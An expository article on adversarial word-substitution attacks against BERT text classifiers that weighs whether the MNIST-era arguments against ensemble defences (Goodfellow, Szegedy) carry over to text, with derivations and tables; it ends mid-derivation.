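# Adversarial examples and ensemble defences in BERT text classifiers: does the MNIST argument carry over?

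## Text classifiers, adversarial examples and ensembles

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed so slightly that a person would still give it the same label, but that a classifier now gets wrong. One possible defence is an ensemble, which combines the outputs of several classifiers in the hope that they make different mistakes. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) tried this with twelve neural networks trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The ensemble misclassified 91.1% of the digits they had altered to fool it. Goodfellow et al. attributed this weakness to how closely such networks resemble linear models, whose output is a weighted sum of their inputs.

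Six years later, Mein, Hartman and Morris (2020) asked in *FireBERT* whether that conclusion holds for text. They used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that others adapt to tasks such as sorting reviews into positive and negative. They claimed that BERT classifiers are "sufficiently removed from simple linear behavior" to make ensembles worth reconsidering. Testing this claim takes care because their experiments changed the inputs from pixels to words and used a different kind of ensemble, as well as a different model.

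### From scores to labels

A text classifier is a function from texts to a fixed set of labels. It learns that function, as Minneker (2026), in *Text Classification*, sets out, from example texts that already carry labels. In between come numbers. For each possible label the classifier computes a score, the logit, and its prediction is the label with the highest one. A formula called the softmax turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of $K$ labels into probabilities:

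$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

If a film-review classifier gives "positive" a logit of 2 and "negative" a logit of 1, the probabilities are about 0.73 and 0.27. Logits of 12 and 11 give the same probabilities, which depend only on the difference between the logits.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two labels tie for the highest logit. The closer an input is to this boundary, the smaller the change needed to alter its predicted label. An adversarial example is an input that has been changed so that it crosses the boundary while a human reader's judgement of it stays the same.

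The shape of the boundary depends on the classifier. The simplest kind of text classifier uses word counts. *Logistic Regression for Text Classification* (O'Connor, 2024) describes how it stores one weight for every pair of word and label. A text's score for a label is the sum of its word counts, each multiplied by the word's weight for that label. This model is linear, so its boundary is flat, and swapping one word for another changes the score by the same amount whatever else the text contains. In a nonlinear model, the boundary can bend, and the effect of a swap can depend on the surrounding words.

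An MNIST classifier takes a 28 by 28 pixel image as a list of 784 numbers and labels it as one of the ten digits. Goodfellow and colleagues note that the images are nearly binary, with each pixel roughly recording "ink" or "no ink".

### How BERT classifies a text

BERT is a transformer, a type of neural network built from attention layers. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) still describe it as the most widely used bidirectional encoder in their textbook chapter *Masked Language Models*. The details below come from *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018).

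BERT first splits the text into tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000 words and word fragments. It then turns each token into an embedding vector, a list of 768 numbers in the smaller of the two published versions. That vector is the sum of three learned vectors: one for the token, one for its position, and one for whether it belongs to the first or second sentence of a pair. Every input starts with a special classification token, which doesn't stand for any word.

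The vectors then pass through twelve layers. In each layer, an attention step updates every token's vector with a weighted mix of information from all the tokens, using weights computed from the vectors themselves. A small feed-forward network then processes each vector separately. The vector for "extra" therefore depends on the words on both sides of it and, when the input is a pair of sentences, on the words of the other sentence too.

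Training has two stages. The first, pre-training, needs no human labels. The training program picks 15% of the tokens at random, and the model predicts the original tokens from their context. Because the mask marker never appears in later use, the program replaces only 80% of the chosen tokens with it, swaps 10% for random tokens and leaves 10% unchanged. In a second exercise, the model predicts whether the second of two passages followed the first in the source. The pre-training text was about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia.

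Fine-tuning adapts the result to one task. The developer adds a classification head, a table of weights that converts the final vector $C$ of the classification token into one logit per label:

$$z = C\,W^{\top}$$

With three labels, $W$ adds 3 × 768 = 2,304 parameters to the roughly 110 million in pre-trained BERT. Training on labelled examples then adjusts all of them. The head alone is a linear model, so any nonlinearity must come from the layers below it, which compute $C$ from the words.

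### Entailment and sentiment

Most tests of adversarial text on BERT use one of two tasks. The first is natural language inference, in which the classifier receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and assigns one of three labels. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) define these labels in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is, "contradiction" if it must be false, and "neutral" if neither holds.

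Mein and colleagues give an example in which the premise is "So I have to find a way to supplement that" and the hypothesis is "I need a way to add something extra." A BERT classifier correctly labelled the pair "entailment". When an attack program changed "something extra" to "something additive", the classifier labelled the pair "neutral", although Mein and colleagues judge that most readers would still label it "entailment".

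The second task is sentiment classification, which labels a review as positive or negative. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the attack program TextFooler, quotes a plainly negative line about a film: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." TextFooler changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", and the classifier, a recurrent network rather than BERT, changed its label from negative to positive.

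Five datasets recur in this literature. The average lengths below come from Jin and colleagues. For the entailment datasets, these lengths are consistent with counting only the hypothesis.

| Dataset | Labels | Material | Size | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | entailment, neutral, contradiction | photo captions and sentences written about them | 570,152 pairs | 8 words |
| MNLI (MultiNLI) | entailment, neutral, contradiction | ten genres of speech and writing | 433,000 pairs | 11 words |
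| IMDB | positive, negative | whole film reviews | 50,000 reviews | 215 words |
| MR | positive, negative | short film-review texts | about 10,000 | 20 words |
| SST-2 | positive, negative | film-review sentences | drawn from 11,855 sentences | one sentence |

To build SNLI, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015, *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*) showed paid workers a photo's caption without the photo and asked for one sentence that was definitely true of the scene, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. MNLI uses the same method with more varied sources, from telephone calls to travel guides. Its training data covers only five of its ten genres, so its test set has a "matched" part from those five and a "mismatched" part from the other five.

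The IMDB data usually comes from Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset*, whose reviews are "highly polar", meaning that the writers strongly liked or disliked the film. MR comes from *Seeing stars*, Pang and Lee's 2005 study of star ratings. According to *Fine-grained Sentiment Classification using BERT* (2019), the sentences in SST-2 originally had one of five grades, from very negative to very positive. SST-2 keeps only the split between negative and positive.

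An attacker has many more places to alter a 215-word review than an eight-word hypothesis, but the review also contains more evidence for the right label, which the attack has to outweigh.

### What counts as a small change

Images have a natural definition of a "small" change. Digital photographs often store each colour value in 256 steps. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a classifier has no good reason to react to changes finer than one step, which people cannot notice. On MNIST they allowed much larger changes, up to a quarter of the range between "no ink" and "ink" for every pixel. People can see these changes but still read the digits easily. So in the MNIST experiments, a change counted as small in practice if the digit's correct label stayed the same, even if the change was visible.

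Only that second test applies to text, because its units are discrete. No word lies a hundredth of the way from "extra" to "additive", and a reader can see every substitution. One can compute a point halfway between the embedding vectors of two words, but no text produces that point, so an attacker who can only submit text cannot use it. The attacker has to choose from a finite but long list of alternatives instead. With ten candidate replacements for each word of an eight-word hypothesis, there are 11⁸ versions, about 214 million, including the original.

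The usual attack on a text classifier is word substitution, which searches for near-synonyms to swap in until the classifier's label changes. Jin and colleagues require that people give the altered text the same label as the original, that it keep the same meaning, and that it read as natural English. A program can check these conditions only approximately, typically with a similarity score from another neural network.

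Replacing a word with a near-synonym can also change the correct label. Jin and colleagues give the example of the premise "a kid with red hat is running", which entails the hypothesis "a kid is running". Changing "kid" to "girl" in the hypothesis makes the correct label "neutral", because the child may be a boy. A classifier that switches to "neutral" is therefore right, and counting the pair as a successful attack would overstate the classifier's weakness. This is less of a problem in sentiment classification. "Engineered" is less scornful than "contrived", but a review that describes characters as "fully estranged from reality" is still negative.

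People do not always agree on entailment labels. When Bowman and colleagues had five people label each of nearly 57,000 SNLI pairs, all five agreed on 58.3% of them. Agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect, was 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral. The word "additive" pushed the classifier to neutral, the label on which people agree least. "I need a way to add something additive" is an odd sentence, and somebody who called it neutral would not be obviously wrong.

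### What the attacker can see and query

In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the model's architecture and all its weights. The attacker can therefore compute gradients, which show which way to change each input number to hurt the prediction most. The MNIST attacks worked this way. Gradients are less directly useful on text, since there may be no word in the direction they indicate, but Jin and colleagues point out that they make it easy to find the words that matter most to the prediction.

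A black-box attacker has no access to the model's internals. In the version that Jin and colleagues study, the attacker submits texts and gets back a label with confidence scores, which are enough to guide a search. The attacker deletes each word in turn, measures how far the score falls, and starts by changing the words whose deletion lowers the score most.

Attacks also differ in which system the attacker searches against. With pre-made adversarial text, the attacker builds text to fool one model and then shows it, unchanged, to another. In a live attack, the attacker queries the defended system itself during the search and can adapt to whatever the defence does. Mein and colleagues ran both kinds of test. This distinction is separate from how much the attacker knows about a model. For example, an attacker can build texts using full access to a home-made classifier, then send them to a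 system they know nothing about.

How to interpret a study's results depends heavily on which test it used. A pre-made test set normally consists of texts that fooled the first model, so that model scores close to zero on it by construction. Any other model, defended or not, may do better simply because it is a different model. The relevant measure for this test is the transfer rate, the share of adversarial examples made against one model that also fool a second. For a live attack, researchers usually report after-attack accuracy, the share of test items that the system still classifies correctly once the attack has tried to change each of them. Mein and colleagues warn that their figures from the two tests are not directly comparable. A defence can do well on pre-made text and still fail against an attacker who is allowed to search again, so live attacks are the harder test and more informative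 about a determined adversary.

### Two kinds of ensemble

The word "ensemble" covers two different constructions. A model ensemble consists of several separately trained classifiers that all receive the same input. An input ensemble is a single classifier run on several altered copies of the input. For the entailment example the copies might replace "additive" with "additional", "extra" or some other neighbour. If $z(\cdot)$ stands for the logits, the averages over $M$ members or $M$ copies are

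$$\bar z_{\text{model}}(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} z^{(m)}(x) \qquad\qquad \bar z_{\text{input}}(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} z\big(x^{(m)}\big)$$

In the first formula the classifier changes from term to term, in the second the text does.

Either kind of ensemble can also vote on the label instead of averaging the logits, and the two rules can disagree. Suppose two members each put the correct label ahead of its rival by 0.5, while a third is badly fooled and puts it behind by 4. Voting picks the correct label, two to one, but averaging picks the rival because the average lead is −1. Averaging does better when two members are slightly wrong and the third is right by a wide margin.

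The two constructions also depend on different conditions. A model ensemble helps if a text that fools one member tends not to fool the others, that is, if transfer rates are low. It therefore matters a great deal how much the members differ. Goodfellow and colleagues gave each of their twelve networks its own random starting weights. BERT classifiers fine-tuned from the same pre-trained copy start with nearly all the same weights, and differ only in the new classification head and the order of the training examples.

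An input ensemble uses one model to classify altered copies of a text and takes a vote, so it doesn't depend on whether adversarial examples transfer between models. It helps if the adversarial text lies in a pocket, a small region of wrong classifications that is close to a correctly classified input but that random sampling seldom hits. Most altered copies then fall outside the pocket and outvote the original. If the wrong region is broad, the copies fall inside it too and the vote is still wrong.

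The 2014 experiment tested a model ensemble, whereas the voting classifiers in FireBERT are input ensembles, each built around one fine-tuned BERT. A good result for them could therefore be consistent with the MNIST finding. A fair comparison would need several separately trained BERT classifiers and an attack aimed at all of them together.

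## What was claimed for MNIST

The case against ensembles rests on two papers that disagree about where adversarial examples lie. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples and guessed that they sit in tiny, scattered pockets. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they fill broad regions, and ran the twelve-network experiment. Ian Goodfellow and Christian Szegedy co-wrote both papers, which may be one reason readers conflate the two.

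### Pockets

Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that gives an image a chosen wrong label. For a classifier $f$, an image $x$ with $n$ pixel values between 0 and 1, and a target label $l$, the problem is

$$\text{minimise } \lVert r \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^n$$

where $r$ is the change and $\lVert r \rVert_2$ its length. Nobody can solve this exactly for a neural network, so they used a standard optimiser, L-BFGS, to find approximate solutions. It found an adversarial example for every image they tried. On MNIST the typical change per pixel was about 0.06 for ordinary networks.

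Random noise did much less damage. With noise of standard deviation 1, the digits were hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right.

This contrast is the main evidence for Szegedy and colleagues' description of adversarial examples as low-probability pockets. They compared these pockets to the rational numbers. A number drawn at random from the real line is practically certain to be irrational, but some rational numbers are arbitrarily close to it. Similarly, adversarial images might almost never appear in a test set and still lie very close to virtually every image in it.

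Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, turned the analogy into a classifier that labels numbers as positive or negative. It gets every irrational number right and every rational number wrong. It scores 100% on randomly drawn test numbers, although there are misclassified numbers arbitrarily close to each one. Tanay and Griffin point out that the analogy doesn't explain why training would produce such a strange rule. Szegedy and colleagues admitted that they did not deeply understand how often adversarial examples occur.

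### The linear account

Goodfellow and colleagues started with a linear classifier, whose score for an input is $w \cdot x = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n$. Suppose an attacker may change each input value by at most $\epsilon$. A change $\eta$ moves the score by $w \cdot \eta$, and each term of that sum is largest when $\eta_i$ has size $\epsilon$ and the same sign as $w_i$. The best attack is therefore $\eta = \epsilon\,\text{sign}(w)$, and it shifts the score by

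$$w \cdot \eta = \epsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \epsilon m n$$

where $m$ is the average size of a weight. To lower the score, the attacker reverses the signs. The limit on each pixel stays at $\epsilon$ however many pixels there are, but the shift grows in proportion to $n$.

If four inputs have weights 0.5, −0.3, 0.2 and −0.4, their average absolute weight $m$ is 0.35, and with $\epsilon = 0.1$ the score moves by 0.14. With the 784 inputs of an MNIST image and the same $m$ and $\epsilon$, it moves by 27.4.

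Random noise has a much weaker effect on the same model. If each pixel goes up or down by 0.1 at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift grows only with the square root of $n$. For 784 weights of similar size, the typical shift is about 1 instead of 27.4. A linear model can therefore resist random noise and still be easy to fool, so the 2013 noise result does not favour pockets over the linear account.

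Neural networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that many are close to it because their designers chose components that are easy to train. They mostly used maxout networks, in which each unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums, so that the whole network consists of linear pieces. If the training loss $J$ is roughly linear around an image $x$ with correct label $y$, its gradient can take the place of $w$:

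$$\eta = \epsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's parameters. This is the fast gradient sign method, which takes one gradient computation and one step. For logistic regression, it produces exactly the worst possible change within the limit. A logistic regression model that distinguished 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%, which rose to 99% after an attack with $\epsilon = 0.25$. A single maxout network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

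The frequent success of such a crude attack is evidence against small pockets, because a step of fixed length, taken without checking where it lands, would rarely end in one. Goodfellow and colleagues also moved one image of a 4 along the attack direction and recorded the ten logits along the way. The logits changed in nearly straight lines, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of $\epsilon$. They traced only one image, but the 89.4% suggests that it was not unusual.

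### Does less linearity help?

If linearity is the cause, a less linear model should resist better. Goodfellow and colleagues tried a shallow RBF (radial basis function) network, whose units respond strongly only to inputs near a stored point. It still mislabelled 55.4% of the attacked digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, against 60.6% on unaltered digits. They called RBF networks "resistant" because of that low confidence, which doesn't help a user who sees only the label. RBF networks also generalise poorly, and the deeper versions they tried either failed to resist the attack or had high error on their training data.

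Li, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, found a similar difference between confidence and accuracy. They trained MNIST networks with different penalties on large weights and attacked them with the fast gradient sign method. The penalty clearly affected the networks' confidence on attacked digits, but the accuracy curves for different penalties kept crossing, so they did not conclude that linearity causes the lost accuracy. Their test is imperfect because a penalty makes the weights smaller without making the network any less piecewise linear.

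Goodfellow and colleagues also tested whether training on noisy digits would protect a maxout network. Randomly adding $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ to each pixel during training left the error under attack at 86.2%, and adding uniform noise between $-\epsilon$ and $+\epsilon$ left it at 90.4%. Training on adversarial examples instead reduced the error from 89.4% to 17.9%. The failure of noise training is equally consistent with the linear account, in which noise mostly cancels out, and the pocket hypothesis, in which random noise would seldom hit a pocket.

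### The twelve-network test

The ensemble experiment tested the hypothesis that each model has its own quirks and that averaging over many models would cancel them out. Goodfellow and colleagues used twelve maxout networks. The random seed changed the starting weights, the order of the training images, and which units were temporarily switched off during training. The attacks used $\epsilon = 0.25$.

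| Target of the attack | Classifier tested | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| One maxout network | The same network | 89.4% |
| The whole ensemble | The ensemble | 91.1% |
| One member of the ensemble | The ensemble | 87.9% |

The ensemble did no better against a direct attack than a single network. The 87.9% error rate is more informative, because that attack used the gradient of only one of the twelve networks. If the other eleven had mostly classified those images correctly, they would have outweighed the one that was wrong.

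The linear account predicts this. The average of $M$ linear models is another linear model, whose weights are the averages of theirs:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M} w^{(k)} \cdot x = \bar w \cdot x$$

The same attack therefore works on the averaged model and shifts its score by $\epsilon \sum_i |\bar w_i|$. Averaging helps only to the extent that the members' weights differ in sign. If two models give a pixel the weights 0.4 and 0.6, the averaged weight is 0.5 and the attack on that pixel is no weaker on average. If the weights are 0.5 and −0.5, they cancel, and changing that pixel does not shift the score.

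Goodfellow and colleagues thought that networks trained on the same task would mostly agree because they all resemble the same linear classifier. To check, they tested a linear (softmax) classifier and an RBF network on adversarial examples made against a maxout network. When the maxout network and the linear classifier were both wrong, they predicted the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% when the maxout and RBF networks were both wrong. This supports the idea of a shared linear component, although Goodfellow and colleagues conceded that such a component did not explain all the errors that carried over between models.

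The experiment used only one dataset, one type of network and one rather large $\epsilon$. The ensemble members differed only in their random seed, whereas some later image ensembles were built to be diverse.

### Transfer in the 2013 experiments

Szegedy and colleagues had already measured transfer on MNIST, with much more varied results. The table gives the error rates of five of their six models on images altered to fool each of the others. Models A and B are linear classifiers, and B has the stronger penalty on large weights. The two networks each have two hidden layers, with 100 units per layer in one and 200 in the other. The last model is a linear classifier on top of an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input. Distortion is the root-mean-square change per pixel.

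| Made to fool | Linear A | Linear B | Network 100 | Network 200 | Autoencoder | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear A | 100% | 11.7% | 2% | 3.9% | 2.7% | 0.062 |
| Linear B | 87.1% | 100% | 35.9% | 27.3% | 9.8% | 0.1 |
| Network 100 | 28.9% | 13.7% | 100% | 6.6% | 2% | 0.058 |
| Network 200 | 38.2% | 14% | 20.3% | 100% | 2.7% | 0.065 |
| Autoencoder | 23.4% | 16% | 9.4% | 6.6% | 100% | 0.086 |

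Transfer rates range from 2% to 87.1%, but some of the lower rates show little if any transfer. Linear B misclassified 11.7% of the images made against Linear A, close to its 10% error rate on the unaltered versions of the same digits. The highest rate is for transfer between two linear models, in the direction with the larger distortion.

These numbers look far more hopeful for ensembles than the 87.9% of 2014, but the attacks differ. The 2013 search stopped as soon as an image crossed the boundary of the model under attack, so a second model with a slightly different boundary could easily still classify it correctly. The fast gradient sign method with $\epsilon = 0.25$ moves almost every pixel by 0.25, a distortion of roughly 0.25 on the 2013 measure. That is about four times as much as was needed to fool the networks in the table.

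In a further experiment, Szegedy and colleagues found that larger distortions transferred between networks more often. They trained two networks of different shapes on one half of the MNIST training images, and a third, with the same shape as one of the first two, on the other half. With minimal distortions, transfer between networks trained on different halves was between 5.1% and 8.2%. When they enlarged the same distortions from about 0.06 to 0.1, keeping their direction, this rose to between 22% and 50%. Between the two networks trained on the same half, it reached 96% and 98%. Random noise of the same size caused errors on less than 3% of the images. Sharing training data mattered more here than sharing an architecture, and the twelve networks of 2014 shared both.

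### Why pockets would not doom an ensemble

If each model had its own pockets, an image in one model's pocket would usually lie outside those of the others, and averaging would correct the mistake. Pockets would defeat an ensemble only if the models had them in the same places. Szegedy and colleagues knew that many adversarial examples transfer between models, but the pocket hypothesis doesn't explain why. Goodfellow and colleagues' main objection to the hypothesis was that they saw no reason for several highly nonlinear models to mislabel the same odd points in the same way. Directions that the models share explain both why the examples transfer and why the ensemble fails.

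In *FireBERT*, Mein and colleagues blur this distinction. They credit "Goodfellow's team" with concluding that there are pockets of adversarial classification and that ensembles offer no protection against carefully constructed examples. The second conclusion is a fair summary of the twelve-network test, but Goodfellow and colleagues explicitly rejected the first, writing that adversarial examples occur in contiguous regions, "not in fine pockets". A 2019 review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, also presents their position as contrary to the low-probability view.

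Correcting the attribution makes the reasoning in *FireBERT* easier to follow. If ensembles fail because their members are all nearly linear in the same way, a model that is far from linear might escape the problem. But nonlinear models can share weaknesses for other reasons, such as having learned from the same data. One explanation that Li and colleagues review is that adversarial changes contain "non-robust features", patterns that are useful for telling the classes apart but easy to disturb. Researchers have even trained working classifiers on adversarial examples alone. Models that rely on the same fragile patterns could fail together whether or not they are linear.

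### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin disputed the linear account. They accepted that the shift $\epsilon m n$ grows with the number of inputs, but pointed out that the ordinary score $w \cdot x$ grows too, so the ratio between the two need not change. To test this, they enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which gave about 50 times as many inputs. Linear classifiers had an error rate of 2.7% at both sizes, and fooling them on 99% of the digits took about the same change per pixel, roughly 0.16. Enlarging an image adds pixels but hardly any information, so the result shows only that a large number of inputs is not enough to make a classifier fragile.

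They also constructed a linear problem without adversarial examples. Every image is random noise on the left, and either all black or all white on the right. A linear classifier learns to ignore the left half, so an attacker who wants to change its answer has to turn the black half white, which makes the image a member of the other class.

Their own explanation is that real images occupy only a thin sheet within the space of all possible images. A boundary can separate the classes correctly on the sheet and still tilt so far that it runs close to the sheet everywhere. Suppose every image has two coordinates, where the first is 1 or −1 depending on its class and the second is always 0. The scores $x_1$ and $x_1 + 10x_2$ classify all the data identically, but an image has to move a distance of 1 to reach the first score's boundary and only $1/\sqrt{101}$, about 0.1, to reach the second's. Almost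 all of that shorter move is along the coordinate that never varies in the data.

Accuracy on ordinary images is a poor measure of such a tilt. In one of Tanay and Griffin's calculations, the data vary a million times less in one direction than in another. Tilting the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle along the low-variance direction changes the label of only 0.2% of the data. On MNIST they produced strong tilts by letting a linear classifier overfit its training images, and the resulting adversarial changes to images looked like faint random noise, as they do for deep networks. They suspected that overfitting also causes adversarial examples in deep networks, but did not demonstrate it.

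Boundary tilting does not support the pocket hypothesis, because a perfectly flat boundary can tilt. For an ensemble, it matters whether the members' boundaries tilt the same way. If overfitting to particular images determines the direction of the tilt, members trained on different data should share fewer weaknesses. The weaker transfer between models trained on different halves of MNIST is at least consistent with that.

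### What later image research found

Research on images has mostly confirmed that the regions are broad. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2017) counts how many perpendicular directions lead from an MNIST image to a mistake. Under a linear approximation, there are 25 such directions if an attack needs only a fifth of the effect of the best possible step of the same length. In tests on a pair of fully connected networks, an average of about 44 directions per image fooled the first network, and about 25 of these also fooled the second. Random combinations of the directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%.

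Convolutional networks, the standard design for images, shared far fewer adversarial directions. They averaged about 15, of which only about two transferred, although random combinations still fooled the second network 63% of the time. Adversarial examples may nevertheless be rare among random changes. Tramèr and colleagues describe them as a negligible fraction of all possible inputs, so the "low-probability" half of the 2013 hypothesis holds up better than the "pockets" half.

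In *How Many Dimensions Are Required To Find an Adversarial Example*, Godfrey (2023) restricted attacks on an ImageNet photo classifier to a random subset of the input values. When the subset was small, adversarial examples were hard to find even if the attack could change those values a lot. This fits the idea that image attacks depend on adding up many small effects.

In the most recent geometric account, the regions are larger still. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. They sampled this set by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until the network's confidence passed 90%. For a standard network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with 3,072 input values each, the samples varied in about 3,060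 independent directions, while real photographs of a class varied in about 10. A set that nearly fills the space comes close to every image in it, so a photograph of a dog is never far from an image that the network labels "cat" with high confidence. Across 18 networks, those that withstood attacks better had sets with fewer dimensions, but even the most robust had about 250. They did not test text classifiers, and name language as a direction for future work.

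Even when these regions are broad, different models may not share them. Tramèr and colleagues found that the boundaries of two MNIST networks lay close together. In the attack direction, the first network's boundary was 1.64 from a typical image, and the distance between the two boundaries was only 0.32. But they also built a modified version of MNIST on which adversarial examples failed to transfer between a linear model and a quadratic one. They concluded that a model vulnerable to direct attack will not necessarily be fooled by examples made against other models.

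## Linear text classifiers and how far BERT departs from them

The linear account explains image attacks as the combined effect of hundreds of small pixel changes. Text attacks usually change only a few words, but each change can be large. Linear text classifiers are still easy to attack, and anyone who knows their weights can find the best attack exactly.

### The exact attack on word counts

For a text with the words $t_1, \dots, t_n$, a linear word-count model with two labels computes

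$$S(t) = b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w(t_i)$$

where $w(t_i)$ is the weight of a word and $b$ is a constant, the bias. The score is the logit of "positive" minus the logit of "negative", so the model predicts "positive" when $S$ is above zero. Replacing the word $t_i$ with a candidate $c$ changes the score by

$$\Delta(i) = w(c) - w(t_i)$$

The other words do not appear in this expression, so no swap alters the effect of any other. Suppose the attacker has a list of acceptable replacements for each word and may change at most $k$ words. The attacker finds the lowest-weighted replacement at each position, notes how far it would lower the score, and makes the $k$ most damaging swaps. No other combination lowers the score further. For an eight-word hypothesis with ten replacements per word, this takes 80 lookups instead of a search through 214 million versions.

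In an invented example, a linear classifier has a bias of −0.3 and weights of 0.3 for "truly", 1.2 for "fun", 0 for "for" and 0.2 for "families". The text "truly fun for families" then scores 0.3 + 1.2 + 0 + 0.2 − 0.3 = 1.4.

| Word | Weight | Weight of the worst replacement | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| truly | +0.3 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| fun | +1.2 | +0.1 | −1.1 |
| families | +0.2 | +0.1 | −0.1 |

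Replacing "fun" lowers the score to 0.3, which is still positive. Replacing "truly" as well lowers it to −0.1, and the label flips. No single swap is enough, so two is the minimum for this text.

Almost three quarters of the damage comes from one word, so the argument that fragility grows with the number of inputs applies poorly to text. Fragility depends more on how much of the score comes from the few words that the attacker may change.

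With more than two labels, the attacker repeats the calculation for each rival label, using the difference between that label's weights and the correct label's. If a program also checks the meaning of the whole altered sentence, the method gives only an upper limit on the damage, not the exact amount, because two swaps that are acceptable separately may be unacceptable together.

### Averaging linear models

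As with pixels, the average of several linear models is itself linear, so the attacker can use each word's average weight to attack the ensemble in the same way as a single model.

Averaging still helps a little if different replacements are worst for different members. Suppose one replacement for "fun" lowers the first model's score by 1.1 and the second's by 0.3, while another lowers them by 0.6 and 1.0. The first replacement lowers the average score by 0.7 and the second by 0.8. The best swap against the ensemble therefore lowers its score by 0.8, compared with 1.1 and 1.0 for the best swaps against each model separately.

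Linear models trained with different random seeds hardly disagree in this way. Logistic regression with a standard squared penalty on large weights has a single best set of weights for a given training set, and every training run that converges ends up close to it. Goodfellow and colleagues expected a linear classifier to learn roughly the same weights even from different subsets of the training data, because it generalises. Voting adds little because models with nearly identical weights change their labels at nearly the same point, even though a majority vote over linear models is not itself linear.

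### Measuring the departure from linearity

Let $\Delta(i,j)$ be the change in the logit when the attacker makes the swaps at positions $i$ and $j$ together. The interaction between them is

$$I(i,j) = \Delta(i,j) - \Delta(i) - \Delta(j)$$

In a linear model, the interaction between two swaps is always zero. In the example, the joint change of −1.5 equals the sum of the separate changes, −1.1 and −0.4. A negative interaction means that the two swaps together do more damage than the sum of their separate effects, and a positive one means that they do less.

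The measurement has to use logits because the softmax is nonlinear. The example's score of 1.4 corresponds to a probability of 0.80 for "positive". Replacing "fun" alone lowers this probability by 0.23, and replacing "truly" alone lowers it by 0.07. Replacing both lowers it by 0.33 rather than the sum of 0.30, so on probabilities the linear model would appear to have an interaction of about −0.03.

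The interaction between two swaps depends on the text, the positions and the replacements, so one pair is weak evidence about a whole classifier. A useful estimate would average the size of the interaction over many texts and pairs, and compare it with the size of each swap's separate effect.

### Why entailment needs more than word counts

A sentiment classifier can label many texts correctly by adding up favourable and unfavourable words. Entailment, however, is a relation between two texts, and a model that counts the words of each separately cannot represent it.

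The premises "A man is sleeping" and "A man is running" can be paired with the hypotheses "The man is asleep" and "The man is awake" in four ways. Two of the pairs are entailments (sleeping with asleep, running with awake) and two are contradictions. Let the score be the logit of "entailment" minus the logit of "contradiction". In a linear model, the two entailments' scores must add up to the same total as the two contradictions' scores, because the two entailments together contain the same words as the two contradictions. To label all four pairs correctly, the model would need the first total to be positive and the second negative, so it gets at least one pair wrong. In terms of the formula, a classifier that labels all four correctly has a positive interaction between the swap in the premise and the swap in the hypothesis.

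The usual remedy is to add features that relate the two sentences, such as a weight $c(p,h)$ for every combination of a premise word $p$ and a hypothesis word $h$. The score becomes

$$S = b + \sum_i u(p_i) + \sum_j v(h_j) + \sum_i \sum_j c(p_i, h_j)$$

where $u$ and $v$ are the weights of single words in the premise and the hypothesis. This model can label all four pairs correctly. But if the attacker changes only the hypothesis, as in the change from "extra" to "additive", the premise stays fixed and every hypothesis word has a fixed total weight, $v(h_j) + \sum_i c(p_i, h_j)$. The model is then linear in the words under attack, and the exact method works again. Solving entailment therefore requires interactions between the two sentences, but these give no protection by themselves against swaps within one of them.

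### Which kind of linearity matters

Researchers use "linear" in several senses when describing BERT and its relatives. A model is linear in its input embeddings if the logit changes at a constant rate as one word's vector moves towards another's. It is linear between layers if a fixed matrix can predict the vectors leaving a layer from those entering it. It is linear across word substitutions if the interactions described above are zero.

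The ensemble argument concerns word substitutions, and it also requires the members to agree on their effects, because a change to the text shifts the average logit by the average of the members' shifts, whatever kind of model they are. If three members shift by −2, −1 and +0.3, the ensemble shifts by −0.9. BERT classifiers would have an equivalent of the linear component that Goodfellow and colleagues thought image networks share if their interactions were small and their single-word effects $\Delta(i)$ were similar.

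Large interactions would undermine the linear explanation, but they would not show that the ensemble members disagree. Mein and colleagues claim that BERT departs from linear behaviour, but they report no measurement of that departure in any of the three senses.

### Gradients as a guide to word swaps

If the logit $F$ is roughly linear in the embeddings, an attacker can estimate every swap from a single gradient computation:

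$$\Delta(i) \approx \nabla_{e_i} F \cdot \big(e(c) - e(t_i)\big)$$

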